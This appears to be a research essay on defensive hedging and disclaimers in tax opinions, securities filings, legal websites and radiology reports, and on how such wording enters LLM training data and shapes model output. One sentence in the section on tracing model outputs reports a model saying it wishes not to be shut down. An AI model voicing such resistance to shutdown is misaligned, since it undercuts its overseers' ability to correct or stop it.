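Defensive care, as opposed to defensive wording, may offer doctors some protection against lawsuits. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* reports that doctors who spend more on their patients face fewer malpractice claims. Extra tests can catch a disease before it does harm, but adding the word "possibly" helps only if it changes what someone does next.

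Radiologists have little chance to learn from experience whether hedging protects them. If about 8% of breast radiologists face a suit in five years, most of them can add "cannot exclude" to their reports for years without being sued, and they would probably have avoided a suit without the phrase too.

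## Cautious wording in legal and corporate documents

Radiologists have to guess whether "cannot exclude" will protect them in court, because no statute establishes that it will. But in parts of US tax and securities law, the rules specify legal consequences for cautious wording. Writers can therefore look up which kinds of caution bring a legal benefit, and researchers can study how documents change when the rules change.

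### Tax opinions

A tax opinion is a formal letter in which an adviser, usually a lawyer, predicts whether a client's tax position would survive a challenge. If a company wants to spin off a division without creating a tax bill for its shareholders, its lawyers may write that the spin-off "will", "should" or will "more likely than not" qualify as tax-free. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, explains that advisers choose carefully among these terms and don't use them interchangeably.

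"More likely than not" means a better than 50% chance of winning. "Should" expresses much more confidence but leaves a significant risk of losing. "Will" is the strongest term, and Rothman takes it to mean there is no material risk of being wrong. Weaker terms, such as "substantial authority" and "reasonable basis", matter mostly for positions on tax returns.

Tax preparers can avoid a penalty if the positions they take on a return are likely enough to be upheld. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that a preparer who understates a client's tax can face a penalty of $1,000 or half the income from that work, whichever is greater. The preparer is generally protected if the position has "substantial authority", or if it has a "reasonable basis" and the return discloses it. Tax shelter positions must be "more likely than not" to be upheld. Preparers can't count the chance that the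 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will never audit the return, so these standards describe a position's chance of being upheld if the IRS does audit.

Smith notes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that "should" isn't directly related to the tax code or regulations, while the levels below it correspond to protections from penalties. Practitioners developed "should" and "will" by custom. Lawyers are reluctant to put numbers on any of these terms, but Federal Tax Procedure's *Thoughtful Article on the Meek and Aggressive Tax Practitioner* (2012) and Wood LLP's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* give rough scales.

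| Term | Federal Tax Procedure | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Not listed | Nearly assured |
| Should | Not listed | About 60% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Perhaps 35–40% | About 40% |
| Realistic possibility of success | 33⅓% or better | Not listed |
| Reasonable basis | 20–25% or better | About one in three |
| Not frivolous | 10% or better | 10–20% |

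The scales rank the terms in the same order but give different probabilities for "reasonable basis". A client therefore learns roughly how strong a position is, but not its exact probability.

Even "more likely than not" can mislead. Townsend (2019) points out that if a tax benefit depends on winning two legal questions, each with a 51% chance of success, the chance of getting the benefit is only about 26% (0.51 × 0.51). An adviser could truthfully write "more likely than not" about each question even though the client will probably not get the benefit. Rothman gives the example of a deal that a court could classify in three ways, with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. The adviser may be confident about which classification is most likely and still be unable to call any of them "more likely than not".

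Tax advisers can also have a reason to sound too sure. A client who needs a "more likely than not" opinion can't use one that puts the chance of winning at 49%, and Townsend doubts that anyone can reliably tell 49% from 51%. The graded terms may not be well calibrated. Testing this would require knowing how often positions at each level win, but the positions that reach court are probably weaker than those the IRS leaves alone.

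### The disclaimer on every e-mail

Circular 230 is the Treasury Department's set of rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS. In 2004 Treasury added demanding requirements for "covered opinions", which could include e-mails as well as formal letters. The adviser had to set out the relevant facts, apply the law to them and state a conclusion. But much of this advice was exempt if it carried a prominent statement that the client could not rely on it to avoid penalties.

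The rule rewarded writers for simply including a disclaimer. According to the Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014), deciding whether advice counted as a covered opinion could take many hours. Adding a footer took almost no time, so the author's cost *H* in the earlier rule for hedging was almost zero, and even a tiny risk of breaking the rules justified the disclaimer. The Tax Adviser (2014) reports that many law and accounting firms added it to every e-mail, and Treasury found it in messages that contained no tax advice.

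Clients couldn't tell from the footer whether the adviser was 55% or 95% sure, only that the advice offered no protection from penalties. Rothman explains that clients who wanted this protection had to ask and pay for it, so a missing footer could mean that a client had done so. But the footer also appeared under routine scheduling messages, which gave readers little reason to read it. By 2014, most practitioners thought that overuse had left the disclaimer with little effect.

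Treasury repealed the covered-opinion rules in June 2014 and expected the disclaimers in e-mail footers to disappear, but one commenter on the proposal predicted that their use would increase. *New Principles Standard in Circular 230 Applauded as Covered Opinion Rules Die*, an article on the IRS website, reports that many practitioners planned to remove the disclaimer. One lawyer's firm planned instead to delete the reference to Circular 230 and add the revised text when appropriate. Counting the footers in e-mails from before and after the repeal would show whether firms followed these plans. If the footers lasted for years, habit would explain them better than fear of the old rule.

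### Warnings attached to company forecasts

If a company predicts 10% sales growth and sales fall, its shareholders may sue, arguing that the forecast misled them. Congress worried that such suits discouraged useful forecasts, so in 1995 it created a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which a company is not liable. Under the U.S. Code, a company qualifies in most private suits if it identifies the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could change the result. It also qualifies if the shareholders fail to prove that its executives knew the forecast was false.

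In theory, the law rewards companies for useful warnings. A specific statement such as "one customer accounts for half our sales" might protect a company, but "results may vary" shouldn't. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) cites a congressional report that rejects boilerplate and a court ruling against warnings that stayed the same while the risks changed. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* describes a case in which the software company MongoDB won protection because its warnings were specific to its business.

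However, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) found that judges were less likely to reject a company's warnings if they were long or contained few names, dates and numbers. The study examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on the warnings. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness was associated with a 13.7% lower probability of rejection, and the same change in length with a 7.6% lower probability. Judges may reject vague warnings less often because they cover more possible disasters. The study is correlational, and it includes only companies that shareholders had already sued.

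The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, also tends to make warnings longer. The same researchers examined a sample of 200 SEC letters about risk disclosures. The SEC asked the company to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only 7.

#### Changes in law and litigation risk

Nelson and Pritchard compared the risk warnings in annual reports from 1996 to 2010 for 181 companies at high risk of shareholder lawsuits and 112 at low risk. These warnings were voluntary until 2005, when the SEC began requiring most public companies to list their main risks. The median high-risk company wrote 265 words of warnings in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median low-risk company never wrote more than 600 during the voluntary period, but its warnings grew sharply once the SEC required them.

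High-risk companies also revised their warnings more. The median overlap with the previous year's warnings, measured by shared three-word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. During the voluntary period, high-risk companies that wrote more than expected tended to have more volatile share prices the following year, so their warnings gave investors useful information. Warnings written out of self-interest can therefore still help investors if the law rewards substance.

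When a company's litigation risk rose, it added warnings, but when the risk fell, it didn't remove them. Nelson and Pritchard expected this, because keeping an old warning has almost no downside. Defensive wording can therefore stay in a document after the risk that prompted it has fallen. Comparing companies gives weaker evidence about motive, because those most likely to be sued may also have had more risks to report.

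Risk warnings can also encourage companies to issue forecasts. Companies that had disclosed no risks before the 2005 requirement issued more forecasts afterward, according to research summarized by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). The researchers attribute this to managers seeing the new warnings as legal protection.

Badawi and Baker (2026), in *Fact, Opinion, and the Function of Securities Law*, trained a language model to classify individual sentences as fact or opinion, counting speculative sentences with "may" or "could" as opinions. Across 17,276 annual reports, the average share of factual sentences in the risk section fell from 56% in 2007 to 48% in 2021, while the section grew from about 4,500 words to 16,000. When a company made its risk section more factual by one standard deviation, its chance of a shareholder class action within two years rose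 by about half a percentage point. Badawi and Baker compared each company with itself over time, but they can't rule out that some companies wrote more factually because trouble had already begun.

The Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* ruling weakened the legal advantage of stating opinions in stock-offering documents. In the federal circuits with the most public companies, shareholders could previously sue over an opinion only if it was false and the company didn't believe it. The ruling added other grounds, such as omitting important facts about how the company had reached its opinion. If companies phrase claims as opinions to limit liability, they should have done so less after the ruling. But in 2,229 prospectuses for companies' first public share sales, Badawi and Baker found a higher share of opinions afterward. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and factual language in annual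 reports was already declining, so the ruling may have slowed that decline without reversing it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that companies quickly adjust their phrasing to the law.

Warning that something "may" happen can create legal risk. According to *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024), some courts read such a warning as implying that the event hasn't happened yet. A company that writes "hackers may steal our data" after a theft could therefore be sued over the warning.

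Generic warnings remain common. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) says legal teams advise companies to list every general hazard, from natural disasters to geopolitical tension. Atkins suggested moving such risks into a shared list outside the annual report, or giving companies a new safe harbor. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor for events that affect most companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, a large investor, argued that investors most need to know how each company is exposed to common risks and what it plans to do about them.

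### "This is not legal advice"

Public websites about law and medicine often carry a disclaimer such as "this is not legal advice" or a referral such as "consult your doctor", and chatbots now add similar lines. A typical referral, near the top of FindLaw's article *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*, directs readers with a specific legal issue to an attorney in their area.

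Disclaimers mainly protect the publisher. A reader who loses a case after following an article might argue that the site owed them the same care a lawyer owes a client, and a disclaimer makes that argument harder. Disclaimers can also help readers, because laws differ between states and medical articles are written without examining the reader.

Publishers of general information may not need disclaimers to protect themselves from liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen by relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy or to warn readers that it hadn't.

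A disclaimer may also fail to have the effect its wording suggests. In *Barton v. District Court* (2005), the same court considered a law firm's online questionnaire for people who had taken the antidepressant Paxil. To submit it, they had to agree that they were not forming an attorney-client relationship. The court still gave their answers the confidentiality that protects communications with a lawyer, because the disclaimer hadn't clearly told them they were giving it up. The two cases suggest that context matters more than stock wording, though neither settles how courts would treat an ordinary medical or legal website.

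### What a model could learn from each kind of text

Readers can learn from a phrase how likely something is only if writers use it more often when the evidence is stronger or weaker. In an invented example, 70 of an adviser's 100 tax positions would win in court. The adviser writes "should" about 42 of the winning positions and 6 of the losing ones, and uses weaker terms for the rest. A client who reads "should" can raise the estimated chance of winning from 70% to 42/48, or about 88%. If the adviser also puts a disclaimer on every letter, the disclaimer alone leaves the estimate at 70%. It would be equally uninformative with any other numbers, because winning and losing positions would still carry the same disclaimer.

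A language model learning to predict whether a tax opinion will say "will" or "should" benefits from using the facts and legal analysis earlier in the letter. To predict a standard footer, it only needs to recognize the end of a tax firm's e-mail. Graded opinions could therefore teach the model to connect wording with evidence, while routine disclaimers could teach it to add a disclaimer whenever a text looks legal. Not every graded opinion would help, since "will" opinions often state the conclusion without the analysis.

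Referrals can be informative if writers use them selectively. "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" identifies which patients should go, which "consult your doctor" on every page does not. Corporate warnings also include both specific and generic text. A warning about dependence on one supplier applies only to some companies, while a warning about natural disasters can appear in any annual report.

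## Which medical and legal texts enter training data

Tax opinions, hospital notes and radiology reports are private, so few are likely to reach a training corpus. Developers build corpora mostly from text they can download, which in medicine and law means journal articles, court opinions and websites. The people who write these texts often have less to fear from a lawsuit than a radiologist does. Judges, for example, have legal immunity for their rulings. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of medical and legal writing but little that was shaped by liability.

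### The shares in documented corpora

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early public corpus that combines 22 sources. PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles, supplies 14.4% of the text, and abstracts from the PubMed database supply another 3.1%. Court opinions from the nonprofit Free Law Project make up 6.1%. These shares include deliberate repetition, since each PubMed Central article appears twice in one pass through the corpus.

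*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that contains only text in the public domain or under an open license. Kandpal and colleagues took 3.7% of their training mix from PubMed Central, 1.9% from court decisions and 0.8% from Regulations.gov, where US agencies publish proposed rules. Another 27.4% came from peS2o, a collection of research papers from many fields. About 39% of its papers count as medicine and 0.5% as law. If the medical papers are as long as the others, they bring the medical share of the mix to roughly 14%, though some articles may appear in both peS2o and PubMed Central. For a short final phase of training on high-quality sources, Kandpal and colleagues kept peS2o but dropped PubMed Central and the court decisions.

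The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, much of it under the name Dolma. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 corpus consists of web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles, code and three collections of scientific and mathematical text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer corpus, Dolma 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, and code and mathematics most of the rest.

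| Corpus | Separate medical sources | Separate legal sources |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 17.5% | 6.1% |
| OLMo 2 | None | None |
| Common Pile training mix | 3.7%, or about 14% with the medical papers in peS2o | 2.7% |
| Dolma 3 | None | None |

"None" means that the developers added no dedicated source, but the web pages and papers in the OLMo corpora still cover both medicine and law.

Legal text can take up far more of a smaller corpus. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model trained on a corpus that is 24% legal and legislative text. In the Turkish corpus of *Mecellem Models* (2026), decisions of the Court of Cassation account for about 3%. Both sources consist of official documents rather than advice lawyers give clients. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes an English model trained partly on Pile of Law, a large collection of legal documents, whose share of the text rises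 from 1.3% in the first stage of training to 13.3% in the third. But this model classifies and compares texts instead of writing them, so its corpus is weak evidence about what chatbots are trained on.

### Health and law on the web

Web pages make up three-quarters of a corpus like Dolma 3, so much of a model's exposure to medical and legal writing depends on what ordinary websites contain. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classifiers to sort the French part of FineWeb-2, a large web corpus. Health was the main subject of about 5% of documents, and law and government of 2.3%. Among French PDFs, the share for law and government was 16.5%, mostly because public authorities publish so many PDFs.

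The health pages were mainly for the public. Public health and policy accounted for 21.9% of them, patient education for 19.9%, commercial pages for 14.5% and wellness and supplements for 7.4%. Clinical cases made up 2.2%, or about one in every 860 documents in the whole French corpus. English websites may differ, and the classifier was least reliable on some of the smaller categories, including clinical cases. Even so, a model trained on such a corpus would learn from far more advice for patients than doctors' descriptions of individual patients.

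Websites that advise patients often carry disclaimers, but the available breakdowns don't count them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages by topic, such as health or crime and law, and separately by format. One format, "Legal Notices", covers disclaimers, terms of service and privacy policies. But each page receives only one format, so an article about chest pain that ends with "this is not medical advice" would normally be labeled as an article. The share of pages labeled as legal notices would therefore miss many disclaimers that accompany medical information.

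### Why hospital notes are missing

Hospitals can't freely publish patients' notes because they are confidential and privacy law restricts their release. *The Word and the Way* (2026), which describes German medical language models, attributes the shortage of German training data to the sensitivity of medical information and strict privacy rules. Removing names helps, but a rare disease and a few dates may still identify a patient.

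The best-known exception is MIMIC, a set of records from a Boston hospital with the identifying details removed. It includes 2.6 million discharge summaries and radiology reports. Researchers must sign a data-use agreement that forbids them to pass the records on, so they can't add MIMIC to a public corpus without breaking the agreement. The restrictions also affect which models researchers can use. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three language models on MIMIC notes and ran each on a different cloud platform to comply with data-retention rules.

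Private records sometimes leak onto the web. The Olmo 3 team used language models to find PDFs that link medical or other sensitive information to a particular person, and removed those of a type not meant for publication. This filter and a related check for items such as government ID numbers removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that stage. The filter should remove a leaked discharge summary but keep a published case report about the same illness. The team did not describe an equivalent filter for web pages, so some private records may have remained in the web data.

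A few specialized models were trained on hospital notes. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) describes further training of a Finnish language model on about 43 million tokens of private patient records, inside a secure computing environment. Dolma 3, a general pretraining corpus, is almost 140,000 times as large. ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC notes, and the University of Florida and New York University trained GatorTron and NYUTron on notes from their own hospitals. Researchers use these models mainly to classify records, extract information and predict outcomes, so they don't account for general chatbots writing "cannot exclude".

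### Indirect routes

#### Journal articles and case reports

Doctors who publish a case report may quote or paraphrase the original radiology report. Case reports are easy to collect. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes using public interfaces to download case reports from PubMed Central and federal appeals opinions from CourtListener, the Free Law Project's archive, for an experiment on how models acquire knowledge.

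Case report authors usually know the final diagnosis by the time they write, so they can state plainly what the radiologist could only suspect in the original record. They also write for reviewers and colleagues rather than for a possible trial. Journal articles still contain many hedges, but Hyland attributes them to the open questions and expert critics that writers face, without mentioning malpractice.

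#### Court opinions

In a malpractice or disability case, the judge may quote a doctor's notes at length, which puts real clinical wording into a public document that developers already collect. The quoted notes are an unusual sample because somebody went to court over the patient's care or condition. An opinion may also explain that a vague report contributed to a patient's injury, in which case the training text includes both the hedge and its legal consequences.

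#### Company filings and e-mails

Annual reports are the clearest public example of text shaped by liability, since Nelson and Pritchard found that companies at high risk of lawsuits wrote much longer warnings. None of the Pile, the Common Pile and Dolma 3 lists company filings as a separate source. The SEC publishes these filings online, so web crawls may include some, but their share of these corpora is unknown.

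The Pile includes e-mails from the energy company Enron, which make up 0.14% of its text. These e-mails give a model examples of how lawyers and executives wrote to one another, but not of the tax disclaimers that the Treasury rules of 2004 encouraged, because Enron collapsed in 2001.

#### Advice forums

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes one on law and one on medical science, supplies 5.1% of the Pile and 13.5% of the Common Pile mix. Most of its questions are about programming and other subjects outside law and medicine. People who answer legal questions online often begin with "I am not a lawyer", sometimes shortened to "IANAL". Few of them are likely to be sued, so the phrase may reflect forum custom more than legal risk. It is also usually true, so readers learn from it that the advice does not come from a lawyer.

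#### Text written by earlier models

After its main pretraining, Olmo 3 trained on a further 100 billion tokens. About 58% of these came from sources that its developers label synthetic, meaning that language models wrote or rewrote much of the text. A model trained on such text can pick up caution that an earlier model learned from people or from its raters. Most of the synthetic text concerns mathematics, code and general knowledge, so it may contain few medical or legal disclaimers. Notes that doctors draft with AI could become another source of model-written text if hospitals allow developers to train on them.

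### What filtering does to disclaimers

Developers remove duplicate documents because repeated text wastes computation and makes models more likely to memorize it. Whether this also removes disclaimers depends on how much text has to match. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their twenty-word sequences. Suppose two health websites publish different 1,000-word articles that end with the same 100-word disclaimer. Each article contains 981 overlapping twenty-word sequences, and 81 of them fall entirely within the disclaimer. The articles share only about 8% of their sequences, so both stay in the corpus with their disclaimers.

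After removing duplicate and near-duplicate documents, the Olmo 3 team also deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words of English) from the rest, keeping at least one copy of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text. A long standard disclaimer would become much rarer, but dozens of copies might survive because the team processed the corpus in 57 separate parts. "This is not legal advice" is only 24 bytes and would usually remain. It could still be deleted as part of a longer website footer, because the procedure also removes short text between repeated passages.

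Some developers filter or rewrite text to remove standard wording. Kandpal and colleagues wrote rules to remove repetitive text, such as license statements and document preambles, from court decisions and government documents, but not from web pages. Huang and colleagues instructed a language model to rewrite medical pages with a higher density of medical terms and no filler, without changing the meaning. Such rewriting could remove a disclaimer but keep a hedge such as "possible pneumonia". They checked the results for invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relationships, but none of these categories specifically covers lost or weakened hedges.

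Quality filters can instead increase the share of cautious text. The Olmo 3 team scored web pages with a classifier trained on examples of good text, including ChatGPT conversations. If those conversations contained many disclaimers or hedges, the classifier may have scored similarly cautious pages higher. The team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a disclaimer on a high-scoring health page could be repeated even after earlier steps had removed copies of it from other pages.

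Filters also affect which subjects appear in training data. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to find the mixture of web pages that best prepared a model for MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The resulting mixture contained more health pages and academic writing than the original corpus. A popular filter for educational value shifted the mixture in a similar way. A developer trying only to improve test scores could therefore unintentionally train a model on more cautious medical writing.

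The published accounts report how many documents or bytes each data-cleaning step removed, which doesn't show how the step affected disclaimers. Researchers could measure this by counting a phrase such as "consult your doctor" before and after each step. They would also need to record whether each instance appeared in a footer or in advice about specific symptoms, since a referral given only for certain symptoms is more informative than one repeated on every page.

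### What nobody has counted

Researchers have counted hedges in some kinds of documents, such as the radiology reports that Callen and colleagues searched. Du and colleagues compiled a list of 91 cues, ranging from firm denials such as "no evidence of" to "cannot exclude" and "rule out". They chose documents that expressed several degrees of certainty, so their sample can't show how common hedges are in hospital notes generally. These counts also don't show why doctors used the phrases.

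Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of self-protective hedges in a training corpus. The closest research is *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which looked for training examples that influenced the confidence scores models gave their own answers. In one model, OLMo2-13B, examples that merely contained language about confidence had more influence than examples about the subject of the question. This method could help find cautious text that affects a model, but it wouldn't show why its author was cautious.

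Disclaimers would be easier to count than self-protective hedges, because "not a substitute for professional medical advice" has a fairly clear purpose wherever it appears. To estimate how often a word like "possible" is self-protective, researchers would need something like the comparison of military radiologists' reports on patients who can and cannot sue. Those reports are confidential, so an estimate from them would not directly apply to the public text in a corpus.

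Even a good estimate for Dolma 3 might not hold for the most widely used chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish a full breakdown of the data behind their leading models. Many developers that release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't release its training text either. Any of these companies might have licensed medical textbooks, legal databases or hospital records with the names removed, and outsiders can't tell how much such text their training data includes.

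## What a model can learn from hedged text

Pretraining scores a language model only on how much probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 reports that begin "patchy opacity at the left base" continue with "cannot exclude pneumonia". If the model gives the phrase a probability *q*, its average penalty is −0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.3. The model therefore scores best when its probability matches how often radiologists use the phrase at that point.

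To get close to 30%, the model can use anything in the earlier text that tends to accompany hedging. Genre helps, because radiology reports contain "cannot exclude" far more often than cookbooks do. Topic helps too, since radiologists hedge about half of their statements about pneumonia and almost none about a collapsed lung. Neighboring words such as "opacity" improve the estimate further. The formula has no term for the model's own ability to tell whether the patient has pneumonia, and a model trained only on text never sees the X-ray that made the radiologist unsure.

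A model's hedges can still track its uncertainty indirectly. People often hedge about subjects that are also hard for models, so a model that copies them will sometimes hedge when its own answer is unreliable. But it will also hedge about a disputed subject it happens to predict well, and it will state an obscure fact flatly when its answer is only a guess, because experts state such facts flatly.

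Pretraining directly scores the probability a model gives to each possible next word. But the word "probably" counts as correct whenever the author wrote it, regardless of how likely the model itself is to be right. This may help explain why Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave to multiple-choice options were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated.

Models can nevertheless learn how strong a hedge sounds. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* used four language models to compare sentences from chest X-ray reports and rank 42 common hedging phrases by certainty. Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on an average of 78% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model can therefore learn roughly how readers understand "cannot be excluded" without learning when to use it.

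### How defensive use dilutes a phrase

Suppose that 1,000 reports say "cannot exclude pneumonia". In 100 of them, the radiologist saw something suspicious, and the patients have a 40% risk of pneumonia. In the other 900, the radiologist added the phrase for legal protection, and the patients have a 4% risk. About 76 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 40 in the first group and 36 in the second. Someone who knows only that a report contains the phrase should put the risk at 7.6%, although no patient has that risk.

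| Share of uses that are honest | Average risk when the phrase appears |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 4.4% |

Defensive use of the phrase can leave the patients who most need follow-up without it. With the invented figures used earlier, where follow-up does a patient 1 unit of harm and a missed pneumonia does 10, follow-up is worthwhile above a 10% risk. A treating doctor who can't tell the reports apart minimizes total harm by ignoring the phrase, which misses 76 cases and causes 760 units of harm. Following up everyone would cause 1,000. If only the 100 honest reports contained the phrase, the doctor could follow up those patients and miss the other 36 cases, for a total of 460. The average risk drops below 10% once more than five-sixths of the uses are defensive.

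This arithmetic applies to a doctor, a simple statistical program and a language model. Reading a million more reports with the same mix would only make the estimate of 7.6% more precise. Context can help. For example, if the 100 honest reports describe a faint shadow and the 900 defensive ones describe clear lungs, the description separates the patients, and the phrase adds nothing to it.

A model that interprets the phrase correctly may still overuse it. Suppose the 900 defensive reports are among 3,000 that describe clear lungs. The phrase then follows 30% of those descriptions, so a model that predicts reports well will write it about 30% of the time. Even if the model could infer that these patients' risk is only 4%, writing the phrase less often would make its predictions worse.

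### Tracing stated confidence to training text

Xia and colleagues used TracVC, a method for finding the training examples behind models' confidence scores, to test whether those scores depend more on text about the subject or on text about confidence. They asked models 4,817 questions, such as "What genre is Foxy Brown?", from five general question-answering benchmarks. Each model first gave only an answer, then a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was correct.

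For each question, Xia and colleagues used a keyword search to find ten content-related training examples, which shared words with the question and answer. They used a second search to find ten confidence-related examples, which shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They ran both searches separately on pretraining and post-training data.

They then estimated each example's influence by comparing gradients. A gradient describes how small changes to a model's internal numbers would change its error on a particular text. If the gradients for a training example and for the model's exchange about Foxy Brown point in similar directions, training on the example should make that exchange more probable. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they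 point in opposite directions.

Comparing each of the ten content-related examples with each of the ten confidence-related ones gives 100 contests per question, each won by the example with the higher influence score. The final measure is the number of content wins divided by the number of confidence wins, added up over all questions. If content won 60 contests and confidence won 40, the ratio would be 1.5.

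| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that content-related examples won about 44% of the contests, and 1.42 means that they won about 59%, so both kinds of text mattered in both models. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Their conclusion fits the results for OLMo2-13B better than those for the two smaller models.

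They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial style. But Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, which describes earlier research with a different influence method, reports that influential texts became more abstractly related to the models' outputs as models grew. When a model with 810 million parameters (the internal numbers it learns) expressed a wish not to be shut down, the most influential texts shared only phrases with its response, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, they shared themes such as survival. The two projects studied different outputs, so both could be right, but it seems doubtful that larger models generally copy more superficially.

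The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how the researchers summarize the scores. Content-related examples lost most of the comparisons, but their average influence was higher. Influence estimates for single examples are noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining the model, so Xia and colleagues prefer to count wins over many examples.

They also repeated the calculation without the model's stated probability, and the ratios barely changed, to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign of the method's robustness. It could also mean that the ratio depends mostly on the question, the answer and the request for a probability, and reveals little about why the model chose 0.9 rather than 0.6.

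The keyword search can miss a relevant document that uses different words, or pick up an irrelevant one that happens to contain "confidence". The search of pretraining data used an existing index of Dolma 1.7, an older version of the corpus, so it may have missed text that the OLMo 2 models were trained on.

Xia (2026) also reports, in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, that models' stated confidence often failed to change appropriately when the meaning of an answer changed. This gives some support to the idea that the numbers are partly a matter of style, though poor self-knowledge could have the same effect.

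TracVC has not been applied to clinical hedges. A model might produce unreliable probabilities about music and still use "cannot exclude" sensibly. Researchers could adapt the method by asking a model about X-ray findings and comparing training examples about the same finding with examples that only contain the same hedge.

### References to scans the model never saw

The closest known case of models copying a clinical habit involves comparisons with earlier scans. Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an older one and write that the heart size is "unchanged". Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the chest X-ray reports in MIMIC for 18 keywords associated with such comparisons and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports with comparisons is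 somewhat lower, since "change" can also describe a current finding, as in "emphysematous change". Systems trained on these reports invented comparisons. One described the heart's outline as "stable" when it had no earlier X-ray to compare with.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports referred to earlier reports it had not been given. After the researchers deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and restarted pretraining, the invented references fell by 99.8%, while a score for clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. This is strong evidence that the invented references came from the training text.

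Removing only some references to earlier exams from the training data may not stop a model from producing them. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) began with a model that mentioned earlier exams in about 52% of its reports. They used GPT-4 to remove such references from almost 20,000 training reports, but about 40% of the references remained. After further training on the edited reports, the model mentioned earlier exams in 56% of its reports. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem, but the 2023 result suggests that it can if the cleaning is nearly complete and happens before pretraining.

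Training the model to prefer each edited report over its original did work, cutting the number of lines mentioning earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, depending on the version. The most effective version may have become less accurate. Experts who reviewed 33 cases found a major error in 85% of its reports, compared with 64% for the original model.

A model can also learn when a comparison is appropriate if its training data includes what the radiologist was comparing. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained two versions of the same model by next-word prediction. One version received a single X-ray for each report, and the other also received the reason for the scan, earlier studies and other context when available. They then tested both without this context and counted words such as "unchanged", "new"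 and "worsening".

| Part of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second version had partly learned to make comparisons only for patients with something to compare. By analogy, a model that sees the X-ray should be better able to connect "cannot exclude pneumonia" with a faint shadow. But an X-ray does not show whether the radiologist feared a lawsuit, so adding images would not help a model recognize which hedges are defensive.

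Inside a model, the habit can also be partly separated from medical content. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on pairs of reports that differed in whether they mentioned the past. They used the differences to find a direction associated with historical comparison, then shifted the activity along it while the model wrote. A score for invented comparisons fell by about a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189, and the reported findings became more accurate. The researchers describe the comparisons as a stylistic default that overrides what the image shows.

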